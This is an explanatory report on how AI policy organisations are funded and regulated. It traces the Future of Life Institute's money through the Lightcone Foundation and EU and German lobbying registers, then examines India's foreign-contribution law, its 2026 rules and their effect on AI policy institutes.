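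The Silicon Valley Community Foundation poses a different difficulty because it hosts donor-advised funds. A donor pays into a fund, takes the tax deduction and later recommends charities to receive grants, which are made in the foundation's name. The €377,000 may therefore have come from one donor or several, and they may live anywhere.

The Future Society also wrote in its entry that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, together provide 10% to 12.5% of its yearly revenue, but the five contributors account for all but 3.5% of its budget. Either revenue was higher than the budget that year, or some of the five were also sponsors. Published accounts would probably show which, but the register doesn't require them.

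The register also doesn't require anyone to explain what a contribution was for. American tax returns do, so they can reveal more about lobbying in Brussels than the EU's own records. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a commercial database of American funders, lists a $120,000 grant from FLI to The Future Society for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". FLI was also lobbying on that law itself. An official who heard similar arguments from both groups might have thought they were independent, and would have had to read The Future Society's list of contributors to learn that FLI was partly funding it. The grant doesn't mean that FLI dictated The Future Society's position, and The Future Society stated in its register entry that it represents only its own interests.

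The register is better at showing access. The Future Society had good access for a group with four people working part-time on EU affairs, the equivalent of two full-time posts. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings with commissioners' advisers, though two were on the same day with the same official and look like one meeting counted twice. Five of the listed meetings were about the AI Act. Werner Stengg, who advised two of the Commission's vice-presidents on the subject, attended four of those five.

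### How the Future of Life Institute became its own donor

Germany also has a lobbying register, for people who lobby the Bundestag or the federal government. It has a similar 10% threshold for naming donors, but applies it to total gifts instead of the whole budget. Its entries can contain more detail, including the measures a group wants to change and a copy of its accounts.

According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), FLI received about €38.49 million in gifts in 2025. About €38.46 million of that, or 99.9%, was an unrestricted donation from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI set up the foundation with its own money, so it would be wrong to conclude from these figures that FLI depends on one very rich outside backer.

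The first clue is in the accounts attached to the German entry. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 put the donation at $45,197,838 and class Lightcone as a related organisation, because FLI's executive director sits on its board. To find out where Lightcone got the money, a reader has to turn to American tax records and follow it from 2021:

1. **2021:** FLI received $670.5 million in contributions, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of its tax returns. Almost all of that was Buterin's cryptocurrency. FLI then lost about $124 million on asset sales that year and another $151 million on its investments in 2022, so the gift was worth far less than its headline value.
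2. **2022:** FLI made grants of $372.7 million, as Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show. Lightcone came into being the same year and received $162,587,667, all of it from related organisations, according to tax data published by Siviq. The public copy of the return withholds the contributors' names. But Kindora lists a grant from FLI of exactly that amount "to establish the Lightcone Foundation".
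3. **2023 to 2025:** Lightcone passed money back. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants to FLI of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* record gifts of investments in those same amounts for 2023 and 2024. The $45.2 million followed in 2025.

Kindora dates the founding grant to 2025, which can't be right, because FLI's grants to all charities came to only $26.7 million that year and Lightcone's tax return shows the money arriving in 2022. The matching amounts establish the rest of the chain, but some of the money Lightcone gave FLI in 2025 may not have come from Buterin, since Lightcone has had investment income and may have had other donors since 2022. Lightcone also holds only part of what Buterin gave, because FLI gave about $210 million to other recipients in 2022.

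All four members of Lightcone's board in 2022 (Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn) were also among FLI's five directors. If that board is still in place, mostly the same people decide how much Lightcone gives FLI and how FLI spends it. The German entry is therefore unfair to FLI, because it might suggest that FLI answers to an outside funder.

None of this looks like an attempt to hide the money. Charities often keep an endowment in a separate foundation, and FLI discloses Buterin's gift on its website. But the website's *Finances* statement doesn't mention Lightcone and the German entry doesn't mention Buterin, so a reader needs both, and the American tax returns, to see that they describe the same money.

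FLI has also described these transfers differently from year to year. According to InfluenceWatch, FLI put its 2023 income at $624,714, with $600,000 of that from one individual, and said Buterin's gift covered the rest of its costs. Its audited accounts for the same year show contributions of $4,874,714. The difference is exactly the $4.25 million from Lightcone, which FLI evidently regarded as a withdrawal from its savings. The German register lists the 2025 transfer as a gift from a donor. Both descriptions are defensible, but the 2023 one makes it much clearer who is really paying.

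The chain can easily get longer. If Future of Life Europe, another of FLI's related organisations, registered in Brussels and lived on grants from FLI, its entry would list FLI as its funder. FLI's German entry lists Lightcone, and Lightcone's public tax return lists no one. A reader could therefore miss Buterin even if every entry were accurate.

The same problem may affect The Future Society. In 2022 Lightcone paid $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that provided 19% of The Future Society's 2023 budget. No published record shows that the charity's contribution came from Lightcone's fund, and the charity has many other clients. If the contribution did come from that fund, Buterin's money would have covered about 37% of The Future Society's budget, nearly as much as its largest named contributor gave, yet the entry does not name him.

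### What FLI spends on lobbying

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) voluntarily reports how much it spends on EU lobbying, which the EU no longer requires of charities. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* quotes FLI's 2024 entry in the EU register, where FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did this work, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts. Other official records contain very different figures.

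| Record | Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU register | 2024 | €446,619 | Advocacy towards the EU, including salaries and consultants |
| American tax return | 2024 | $36,665 | "Lobbying" in Europe |
| American tax return | 2024 | $1,573,199 | "Policy" work in Europe |
| German register | 2025 | €0 | Lobbying of the Bundestag and federal government |

The American figures come from FLI's 2024 return, as Siviq presents it. Much of the gap between them and the EU figure probably comes from different definitions of lobbying. American tax law uses the term mainly for attempts to influence particular legislation, and limits how much of it a charity may do. The EU's definition also covers research, position papers and open letters that aim to influence policy. Some of what FLI calls policy work in its tax return would therefore count as lobbying in Brussels. The rest may concern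 Britain, other European governments or the United Nations, so the $1.57 million can't simply replace the EU figure.

The German zero is harder to explain. FLI declared no lobbying costs and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025, but in the same entry it named three people who lobby for it, including Tegmark, its president, and described occasional events and direct meetings with members of the Bundestag. If the three spend only a few hours on this work, their time might round down to zero. But FLI also stated that it uses outside contractors, and a contractor's entry in the Bundestag Lobbyregister (2025) lists FLI as the client for work on a treaty about autonomous weapons, including arranging meetings with members of the Bundestag and ministry staff. Unless the contractor worked unpaid, or FLI paid all its fees in another year, the zero for costs looks like a mistake.

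Some lobbying could reasonably belong in either the EU or the German register. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) shows that until October 2025 FLI's German entry included a request that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require checks by qualified, independent third parties. The code is an EU document, but a German minister can press for changes to it. A group that counted such work only in Brussels would understate its lobbying in Berlin, but counting it in both registers would inflate the total.

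FLI's EU figure is more comparable to the technology companies' figures than its worldwide budget is, and it is less than 5% of the €10 million reported for Meta. Adding all of FLI's European policy work and the $851,547 it spent on communications in Europe in 2024 would bring the total to roughly a quarter of Meta's figure, though much of the communications work was for the general public.

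## How does India decide who may receive foreign money?

Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), groups need the Home Ministry's approval before they can take foreign money, and the ministry can later withdraw that approval. The EU register leaves groups free to take foreign money. The FCRA long predates AI lobbying, but it covers any institute that wants a foreign foundation to pay for policy research.

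### From the 1976 law to the 2010 Act

Parliament passed the first version of the law in 1976, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended many civil liberties. Officials justified it as a defence against subversion. In *Indian Social Action Forum (INSAF) Versus Union of India*, Justice Rao (2020) quoted an earlier judgment that described the law as shielding journalism, the courts and politics from foreign powers trying to destabilise the country.

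The 1976 law let an organisation "of a political nature" take foreign money if the government agreed, but the 2010 Act that replaced it bars such organisations from taking any. The new Act also limited registrations to five years, including those that groups already held, so every recipient has to go back to the ministry regularly.

### What counts as foreign money

*The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (India Code, 2010) defines a foreign contribution as a donation or transfer of goods, currency or securities from a foreign source. Foreign sources include foreign governments, companies, foundations and citizens, but not the United Nations, the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The Act classifies individuals by citizenship rather than residence, so an American living in Bengaluru is a foreign source, but an Indian citizen living in California is not.

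Foreign money also remains legally foreign however many people pass it on, as does any interest it earns. An American foundation therefore can't avoid the Act by giving through an Indian charity. In the EU register, by contrast, intermediaries make donors hard to trace.

Businesses have more freedom because a fee for goods or services in the ordinary course of trade isn't a foreign contribution. A foreign AI company could hire an Indian consultancy to write a policy paper without asking the ministry, but a foreign foundation that wanted to fund the same paper with a grant would need a recipient with government approval.

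In 2016 Parliament also narrowed the definition of a foreign source. A majority foreign-owned Indian company no longer counts as one if the foreign stake is within India's limits on foreign investment. Parliament backdated the change to 1976. Political parties, which may not accept money from foreign sources, can now accept it from such companies. That weakens the claim that the law keeps foreign influence out of politics.

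### Registration and prior permission

An organisation can get approval through registration or prior permission. Registration lasts five years and allows money from many foreign donors, but the applicant must already have done reasonable work in its field. Prior permission covers a specific donor and purpose, and the applicant needs only a reasonable project. A new AI policy institute would probably have to start with prior permission and apply again for its next grant.

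The ministry should "ordinarily" decide within 90 days. If it takes longer, it must explain why, but the application isn't automatically approved. The ministry can also withhold its reasons for a refusal where India's freedom-of-information law would allow that.

Some conditions are fairly specific, such as the rule that the ministry can't approve an organisation if one of its directors has a criminal conviction or is being prosecuted for any offence. Others leave much more to officials' judgement. The ministry can't approve an applicant that is likely to divert money to "undesirable purposes", or a contribution that is likely to harm the public interest, India's relations with other states, or its "security, strategic, scientific or economic interest". An official who regards AI as essential to India's growth could use the condition on scientific or economic interest against an institute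 that wants limits on powerful models.

Anyone who accepts foreign money in breach of the Act faces up to five years in prison, although the government must approve each prosecution.

### Who may not take foreign money at all

The Act bars election candidates, legislators, political parties, judges and public servants from accepting foreign contributions. It also bars newspaper owners, editors, correspondents, columnists and cartoonists from accepting them. It has exceptions for ordinary pay and some other payments, so a journalist can still receive a salary from a foreign employer.

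The ban on news organisations also covers any group that produces audio or video news, or "current affairs programmes", in electronic form. The Act doesn't define current affairs, which is a problem for think tanks because they often publish online about the subjects legislators are debating that week.

The problem became more pressing in May 2025, when a rule change required groups with publishing activities to obtain a "Not a Newspaper" certificate or swear that they published no news or current affairs (Verma and Ravichander, 2025). In *A refined FCRA can enable India's knowledge economy*, the two consultants supported the law's aims but asked whether a research paper on urban transport policy might count as news. They wrote that editors were increasingly taking legal advice before releasing reports, and that some organisations had replaced long commentaries with infographics.

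### What the Supreme Court said about "political" organisations

The government can also bar an organisation by declaring it to be of a political nature, even if it isn't a party. It must consider the organisation's activities, ideology, programme or party links, give it written notice and allow it 30 days to reply. Under rules made in 2011, one ground covered groups of farmers, workers or students that advance their members' "political interests". Another covered any group that habitually uses strikes, road blockades or similar methods to support public causes.

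The Indian Social Action Forum, a society that opposes globalisation and religious sectarianism, argued that these grounds were too vague and that officials could use them against groups with no interest in party politics. The government replied that nobody has a fundamental right to foreign money and that the law contained enough safeguards against abuse. It also argued that the Forum couldn't rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because that right belongs to citizens and an organisation isn't a citizen.

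In March 2020, the Supreme Court accepted the point about citizenship and upheld the government's power to designate political organisations. But it agreed that "political interests" was vague and open to misuse. To keep the two rules constitutional, the court confined them to organisations involved in active politics or party politics. A group could therefore support a strike or a blockade without losing its right to foreign money, unless it also took part in active or party politics or channelled money for a party.

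Under this ruling, an institute isn't political merely because it asks Parliament for an AI law. Campaigning for a candidate would be much riskier. But the court did not say exactly where active politics begins, and the ministry has other ways to stop an organisation's foreign income.

### How the ministry takes a registration away

The ministry can suspend a registration while it considers cancelling it. The organisation then can't receive foreign money without special permission, and it needs approval to spend what it already has. Since 2020 a suspension can last up to 360 days, which is long enough for an institute that depends on foreign grants to lose most of its staff before the ministry decides.

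According to India Code, the ministry can cancel a registration on any of five grounds:

- The organisation made a false statement when it applied for registration or renewal.
- It broke the terms of its certificate.
- It broke the Act or the rules made under it.
- It did no reasonable work in its field for two consecutive years, or it no longer operates.
- The government believes that cancellation is necessary in the public interest.

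The fifth ground does not require misconduct. The ministry must give the organisation a hearing before cancelling its registration on any ground, and after cancellation the organisation can't reapply for three years. A government-appointed authority takes over the organisation's foreign money and anything bought with it, and returns them if the organisation registers again. A bill now before Parliament would expand these powers over assets.

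The ministry can also refuse to renew a registration if the organisation has broken the Act or its rules. Since 2020 it has been able to check at each renewal whether the organisation still meets all the conditions for a new applicant.

An organisation has 60 days to appeal to a High Court against a cancellation. The Act provides no such appeal against a suspension, though courts can still intervene under their general powers.

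Judges sometimes overrule the ministry, as two judgments from 2026 show. In August the Kerala High Court overturned the ministry's refusal to renew the registrations of two groups that central agencies had accused of funding protests against a seaport. According to The Pioneer's *Kerala HC sets aside denial of FCRA renewal of two NGOs* (2026), the court reasoned that peaceful protest is a constitutional right, so funding it can't be an "undesirable purpose" just because the government dislikes the protest.

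The second judgment took far longer. Justice Bhambhani (2026) recounted in *Socio-Legal Information Centre vs Union Of India* that the ministry suspended the Socio-Legal Information Centre in February 2022 and cancelled its registration that October. The Delhi High Court did not decide the appeal until 26 November 2026, more than four years after the cancellation, and a registration lasts only five years. Jha reported in *Delhi HC slams MHA for not disclosing "secret" inputs* that the court set the cancellation aside and criticised the ministry for withholding the "security inputs" behind it, even from the judge.

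### What the 2020 amendments mean for a research institute

Parliament tightened the Act in September 2020. Three of the changes affect how an institute can organise and pay for its work.

Recipients may no longer pass foreign money on to anyone else, even another organisation with FCRA registration. Previously, a large Indian charity could take €300,000 from a foundation in California, handle the paperwork and give €30,000 each to ten small registered groups. Now the foundation has to make ten separate grants, and each group has to satisfy the ministry and file its own accounts. Many foreign funders won't assess ten small organisations on another continent, and they often use intermediaries to avoid that work. The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* (2026) reported that grassroots groups that had relied on larger ones were cut off from funding.

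This change matters particularly for AI safety advocacy, where funders such as the Future of Life Institute often regrant. An Indian institute couldn't pass foreign funds on to a student group or a new think tank. It also couldn't lead a joint study and give a partner university its share of the grant.

**Administrative costs.** An organisation may spend no more than 20% of the foreign money it receives in a year on administration, unless the ministry agrees to more. The previous limit was 50%, so the ceiling on a €300,000 grant fell from €150,000 to €60,000. In a joint statement with seven other organisations, Human Rights Watch (2026) included managers' pay and travel, rent, utilities, accounting and legal fees among administrative costs. A charity that distributes vaccines can stay within the limit more easily than a policy institute, whose main costs are staff and offices.

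All foreign contributions must first arrive in an account at a designated State Bank of India branch in New Delhi, which gives the government a single place to watch every payment. The organisation can then move the money to accounts elsewhere, but the ministry can act against those accounts too. When it suspended the Socio-Legal Information Centre, it told banks across the country to freeze the accounts from which the group spent its foreign money.

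Several organisations challenged the amendments, but the Supreme Court upheld them, including the ban on transfers, in April 2022, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court upholds law restricting foreign donations to NGOs* (2022).

### The Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR), founded in Delhi in 1973, is the closest precedent for what could happen to an AI policy institute. It studied subjects such as air pollution, sanitation and welfare spending, worked with ministries and state governments, and was regarded as centrist. It also depended heavily on funding from foreign foundations.

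Income tax officials arrived at CPR's office in September 2022 for what they called a "survey", an inspection of its premises and records. *Layoffs, pay cuts* (Rajpurohit, 2023) describes in detail a 33-page notice that the tax department sent CPR that December. The department accused CPR of diverting money from research to activism and environmental lawsuits. Much of the notice concerned a programme funded by Namati, an international legal organisation that had given CPR 115.5 million rupees over five years. Under this programme, CPR worked with a local group in the coal-rich Hasdeo area, where residents were protesting against mines linked to the Adani conglomerate. The department alleged that CPR employees were directly involved in the protest movement.

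CPR denied this. A member of its governing board said that CPR had never brought such lawsuits and that its partnerships were for research and education.

The Home Ministry suspended CPR's FCRA registration in February 2023, which stopped the foreign grants that had provided about 75% of its income. In June, the tax authorities withdrew its charitable tax status, making Indian donors more reluctant to give. Newslaundry (2024) reported that the tax department also claimed that 231.8 million rupees of CPR's income had escaped assessment, a claim CPR challenged in court.

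By July 2023 about 180 of CPR's nearly 240 employees had gone, most of them research associates, programme managers and field workers. Senior researchers took pay cuts of 50% to 100%, and CPR offered the remaining staff contracts of three months instead of a year. One researcher, whose programme relied on the Gates Foundation, stopped coming to the office and looked for consultancy work. Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s FCRA registration* (2024) reported that the suspension had frozen more than 220 million rupees (about $2.6 million) of the money CPR had in the bank.

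The ministry cancelled CPR's registration on 10 January 2024. The reported reasons include both breaches of procedure and objections to CPR's work. The Federal's *Govt cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research* reported allegations that CPR had transferred foreign money to other organisations and put it in the wrong accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea by think-tank* reported that the ministry also accused CPR of using foreign money to harm India's economic interests and support protests.

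CPR said the ministry had also treated policy reports on the think tank's website as current affairs programming. CPR's chief executive, Yamini Aiyar, called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate" and said CPR had complied fully with the law, in a statement quoted by Free Malaysia Today's *India cancels leading think tank’s foreign funding licence* (2024).

If CPR did make prohibited transfers, the ministry had a legal ground for cancellation, however harsh the result. But an office-bearer of the Hasdeo group said the group had a consultancy agreement with CPR. If the ministry was referring to payments under agreements like this, the dispute is partly about when paying for a service becomes passing on a grant. The current affairs allegation has much wider consequences, because almost every policy institute publishes reports online. If a court accepted this reasoning, few of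 them would be safely eligible for foreign money.

CPR appealed to the Delhi High Court, which asked the government for its response in March 2024. Aiyar stepped down the same month. The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal. In the tax dispute, the High Court temporarily blocked the loss of CPR's charitable status. The Wire's *Think Tank CPR* reported that the Supreme Court declined to interfere.

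CPR has survived as a much smaller organisation. In the year to March 2025 it received 9.88 million rupees (roughly $115,000), according to the Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The sum frozen during its suspension was more than twenty times as large. Many of its scholars worked unpaid, and its biggest programme, which studied government accountability, had become a separate organisation. CPR produced about 70 publications that year, down from more than 650, mostly newspaper and online articles, in 2021–22.

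CPR's funding has also changed. The water ministry paid it 6.18 million rupees, apparently more than 60% of its income. Its other main supporters included four state governments, Indian philanthropists and the World Bank, which is exempt from the FCRA. CPR is now much less exposed to foreign influence, but it depends on the governments whose policies it examines. Its three-year ban on applying for a new FCRA registration ends in January 2027.

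### How many organisations have lost their registration

Published totals differ mainly because they come from different dates and leave out different groups. *Regulating Foreign Influence* (Suthar, 2026) has the fullest set, taken from the ministry's online dashboard in July 2026.

| Status in July 2026 | Organisations | Share of all ever registered |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 14,452 | 27.7% |
| Cancelled | 22,498 | 43.1% |
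| Deemed to have ceased | 15,209 | 29.2% |
| Total | 52,159 | 100% |

Amnesty International's *India* (2026) reported that 21,933 organisations had lost their licences by 26 March 2026. This is almost certainly an earlier count of cancelled registrations, which would mean that the ministry cancelled another 565 by July. It excludes organisations whose registrations lapsed. With those included, 37,707 organisations have lost the right to receive foreign money.

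Human Rights Watch used the July figure of 22,498 but described it as the number of cancellations "over the past decade". The dashboard figure is a running total, so the description is right only if the ministry cancelled hardly any registrations before 2016.

These totals aren't broken down by reason, so nobody can tell from them how many organisations lost their registration because of their views. Some had probably closed, failed to file accounts or stopped wanting foreign money. Critics can point to well-known cases such as CPR, Oxfam India and Greenpeace, but the totals don't show how typical those cases are.

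### The government's case and its critics

The government presents the law as a matter of sovereignty. The diplomat Vinay Mohan Kwatra made this argument in August 2026 and said that the United States has similar laws (Hindustan Times, *Regulating foreign funds sovereign step; US has similar laws*, 2026). The government defended the new bill that month, saying it wanted to prevent misuse while still allowing foreign gifts for health, education, research and disaster relief (Mehta, *FCRA Bill 2026 seeks balance between security and foreign funding*, 2026).

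One reasonable argument for checking money before it arrives is that voters who rely on a disclosure register may not learn who paid for a campaign until after it has succeeded. The comparison with the American law, FARA, is weak, though, because FARA requires a group to register but doesn't stop it from taking the money.

Critics argue that officials use the law to silence opponents. In 2016 three United Nations human rights experts urged India to repeal it for that reason. Amnesty International says the cancellations have most affected groups working on minority rights, free expression and the environment. Amnesty is not neutral, since its own Indian arm has lost access to foreign funds.

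The two sides also disagree about international standards. Indian officials often justify the restrictions by citing the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. But in its 2024 review, the Task Force rated India only "partially compliant" on its treatment of non-profits. It called for checks on organisations with a demonstrable risk of terrorist financing, rather than broad restrictions on all non-profits.

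The bans on foreign money for candidates, parties and judges are easy to defend because they hold or seek public power. Extending the controls to research institutes requires better evidence that their foreign grants do harm. In the Socio-Legal Information Centre case, the ministry would not show its evidence even to the court.

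## What do India's 2026 rules mean for AI policy work?

Rules that took effect on 22 June 2026 limit Indian groups' foreign-funded work to an official list of activities. The list includes research institutions and think tanks, so a foreign foundation can still pay for AI policy research, but no entry covers lobbying or political campaigning. A separate bill, still before Parliament in December 2026, would let the government permanently take what a group has bought with foreign money if the group loses its registration.

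### The list of 105 activities

Organisations previously registered under one or more of five broad headings: religious, cultural, economic, educational and social. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) kept the headings but divided them into 105 specific purposes. Applicants must now choose from these purposes and name the states or union territories where they will work. Each additional purpose or state costs only 300 rupees.

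Groups already registered must tell the ministry by 21 June 2027 which purposes and states they want to keep. They don't have to register again, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a government Q&A. A group needs the ministry's approval to add a purpose or state later, and the rules set no deadline for a decision. An institute registered only for research in Karnataka, for example, would have to wait for approval before using a foreign grant to teach a coding course in Hyderabad. Groups therefore have good reason to list in their first filing everything they might plausibly do.

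These are the entries closest to AI research, digital literacy and policy work:

| Heading and number | Wording | What an AI group might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Educational 7 | "Research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs" | Testing AI models, policy studies |
| Educational 13 | "STEM education programmes, science clubs, and innovation fairs" | Student courses on AI |
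| Educational 19 | Awareness of constitutional rights and civic duties, "strictly non-political in nature" | Explaining people's rights when officials use AI |
| Educational 22 | "Youth leadership and civic engagement programmes" | Student debates on AI policy |
| Economic 9 | "employability-oriented digital skilling programmes for youth (IT, coding, electronics)" | Technical training |
| Economic 17 | "Digital literacy, financial literacy, technology access, and digital inclusion programmes" for rural and marginalised communities | Teaching people to recognise AI-generated fraud |
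| Social 22 | "community radio stations, helplines, and awareness platforms" | Public information about AI |

Educational 7 is the entry that matters most to a policy institute. Most entries describe activities, such as running night schools, but this one mainly names kinds of organisation. A think tank could reasonably read it as covering everything think tanks normally do, but a stricter official might accept the research and question the meetings with legislators.

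In an article published by Conventus Law, the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas treats the list of activities as exhaustive, so foreign money can't pay for anything outside it. Another Indian firm, AZB & Partners (2026), considers it unsettled whether work related or ancillary to a listed activity would qualify. Both can be right, because a list can be exhaustive even if it's unclear how much each listed activity covers.

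The list may also be open to challenge in court. The Act mentions only the five headings, and the Supreme Court has held that ministries can't use rules to change the scope of an Act. On that basis, PRS Legislative Research's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* questions whether the ministry had the power to impose the list and the limits by state. A successful challenge could bring back the broad headings, but an institute that ignored the list in the meantime would risk its registration.

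### Trustees, publications and donors

The rules define a "key functionary" as a director, partner, trustee or member of a governing body, or anyone else who controls an organisation or is responsible for managing it. Each key functionary must submit an affidavit when the organisation applies to register or renew. Their pay now counts towards the 20% limit on administrative costs, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, so the salary of a research director who also runs the institute may use up much of that allowance.

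An organisation with foreign key functionaries is "ordinarily" ineligible for foreign money unless those people are of Indian origin, though the ministry can make exceptions. The ministry already applied this restriction as guidance and has now made it part of the rules, according to TaxGuru's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The government's reason is that people with a verified connection to India should govern groups that receive foreign money. A British or American expert can therefore advise the staff of a foreign-funded AI safety institute but usually can't sit on its board.

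The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), an American organisation, thinks the definition might even cover donors. Its *India's FCRA Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) warns that ordinary grant conditions, such as a right to approve how a grantee runs a programme, might count as control. That seems a stretch for a funder who only requires routine progress reports, but less so for one who can veto appointments. Under that reading, a grantee could become ineligible if its funder's representative were American.

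Groups must also list in their annual return everything that they or their key functionaries published that year. If a trustee writes newspaper articles about AI in her own time, for example, the group must report each article's date, title and place of publication, with a short description, even if no foreign money paid for it. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas expects this to encourage self-censorship.

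The form asks only for the organisation's social media accounts, although ICNL writes that groups must also disclose key functionaries' own accounts. The form's examples of publications are books, magazines and newspaper articles, and the ministry hasn't said whether a trustee's social media post counts as one.

The new rule on donors is much stricter than its European equivalent. If a grant comes through a donor-advised fund or another "intermediary remittance vehicle", the recipient must report the ultimate donor's name, postal address and email address. The Future Society's EU entry named the Silicon Valley Community Foundation but not the donors behind it, whom an Indian recipient would have to identify. The form sets no minimum amount, so a group that receives money from a pooled fund may have to name hundreds of small donors.

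The rules don't define "ultimate donor", though. If the Future of Life Institute made a grant in India from the money Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021, the recipient would have to decide whether to name the institute or Buterin.

### Whether the rules exclude policy research

Human Rights Watch and the seven organisations that signed its statement argue that the list effectively excludes policy research, advocacy, campaigning and strategic litigation. The text contradicts them on policy research, because the ministry explicitly listed think tanks. The Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026), a factsheet defending the law, also includes research institutions and "publication and knowledge dissemination" among the things foreign money can pay for.

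They have a stronger case on advocacy, because no entry mentions lobbying, campaigning or lawsuits meant to change policy, although one covers legal aid clinics. The ministry also excluded political content from some of the permitted work, including civic education and contemporary art, without defining "political". Human Rights Watch fears that officials will use the new list to regain the discretion they lost in 2020, when the Supreme Court narrowed the ban on political organisations.

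ICNL offers researchers a more reassuring reading, advising that groups may publish research and impact reports but should avoid political commentary, news and current affairs reporting. IDR's *June 2026 FCRA amendments*, an article for Indian non-profits by the compliance consultant Noshir Dadrawala, gives almost the same advice, as does the Council on Foundations' *2026 Amendments to India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA)*, written for American funders. The three opinions probably aren't independent, since their wording is so similar and Dadrawala sits on ICNL's board.

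The line they draw between research and political commentary is also missing from the rules. The nearest text is a note on the annual return telling groups not to produce or broadcast "any news or current affairs related matters". The Act's ban is narrower, covering audio and video news and "current affairs programmes". The note can't amend the Act, but the officials who check the returns may follow it anyway.

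Many AI policy papers would fall on both sides of ICNL's line. A paper showing that a model can help a novice attack a power grid is research, but an official could call it political commentary if its last page urges Parliament to pass a bill due for a vote that week. According to the Centre for Policy Research, the ministry has already treated policy reports on a think tank's website as current affairs programming. ICNL's advice is therefore a sensible precaution, but following it does not guarantee that the ministry will agree.

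### A Bengaluru institute with an American grant

Suppose an American foundation offers 40 million rupees (roughly $400,000) to an AI institute in Bengaluru. The institute plans to spend 28 million on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, 4 million on a policy brief for Parliament and 8 million on a public campaign for a law requiring such tests. It is FCRA-registered, has Indian trustees, and has listed Educational 7 as its purpose and Karnataka and Delhi as its territories.

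| Work | Can the grant pay for it? |
|---|---|
| Testing models in Bengaluru | Almost certainly |
| Paying a team in California to run some of the tests | No |
| A brief setting out the results and the policy options | Probably |
| A brief urging MPs to vote for a particular bill | Uncertain |
| A public campaign for the law | No |

The tests are ordinary work for a research institution. The rules require groups to spend foreign money on activities in India, so the grant could not fund the team in California. It is less clear whether staff in Bengaluru could use it to rent computing power from a data centre abroad.

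The brief is harder to classify. The institute could argue that think tanks exist partly to advise legislators, and that under the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling a group doesn't become political by asking for a law. An official could answer that no entry on the list mentions advising Parliament. How the institute distributes the brief may also matter. The ministry would struggle to call it news or current affairs if the institute sent it privately to a parliamentary committee, but posting it on the institute's website would raise the risk. The rules thus make quiet lobbying safer than public argument, even though the government defends the law as a transparency measure.

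No entry fits the campaign. "Awareness platforms" comes closest, but asking people to demand a law goes well beyond making them aware of a risk. The institute could ask to add Economic 17 and use some of the money to teach rural communities about AI fraud. That would be a different project, though, and the foundation might not want to pay for it.

If the institute spent the 8 million rupees on the campaign anyway, it would break the rules. TaxGuru reports that the ministry can settle such an offence for 30% of the misspent money or 100,000 rupees, whichever is higher. To settle, the institute would pay 2.4 million rupees. The ministry could also cancel the institute's registration.

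The institute could pay for the campaign with Indian donations, because the list restricts only foreign money. However, the bans on political organisations and news producers apply to the whole organisation, whoever pays for the work. Running the campaign through a separate organisation with no foreign funding would be safer. But if the two shared a trustee, the institute would still have to include that trustee's campaign articles in its annual return.

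According to the Press Information Bureau, groups can register only after operating for three years. Until then, a new institute would need prior permission for this one grant. The ministry can release grants of more than 10 million rupees in instalments, each released only after the institute has spent 75% of the previous one and officials have carried out a field inquiry into how it spent the money.

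If the ministry split the grant into four equal instalments and the institute spent 1.25 million rupees a month, the institute could apply for its second instalment after six months, when it had spent 75% of the first. It would then have 2.5 million rupees left, enough for two months. The rules set no time limit for the inquiry, so if officials took four months, the institute would have to find other money or stop paying people. The 75% condition is older than the 2026 rules, which add a separate application with bank statements and an accountant's certificate.

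The wording of the rules ties the list of 105 purposes to registration and doesn't mention prior permission. This omission is unlikely to help a new institute much, because the ministry must approve the purpose of each prior-permission grant and could refuse one for a campaign.

### The bill on foreign-funded assets

The government introduced the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 25 March 2026. It deals mainly with what happens to a group's foreign-funded property after its registration ends. At present the group can recover the property by registering again, however long that takes. The government argues that states have struggled to take possession of such property and can't be expected to look after it indefinitely.

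The bill would give the job to a new Designated Authority, and a group that failed to restore its registration within a set time would lose the property for good. The authority could give a school to the education department, for example, or sell property that no department could use and pay the proceeds to the treasury. It would have to preserve the religious character of any place of worship.

The government and its critics disagree about how much protection the courts would offer. The Press Information Bureau says groups could seek a review of any order by the authority within 90 days and then appeal to a district judge. ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) says the first transfer of property would happen automatically, without a judge's approval, and appeals would cover only what the authority did with the property afterwards. Both descriptions could be accurate. The first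 transfer would matter most to an institute that lost the use of its computers on the day its registration lapsed.

The government and ICNL also disagree about property bought with mixed funds. The government says the authority would manage only assets created from foreign contributions. ICNL warns that the authority might take all of an asset bought partly with Indian money. On ICNL's reading, if the Bengaluru institute bought servers with 6 million rupees from America and 4 million from Indian donors, it could lose all of them.

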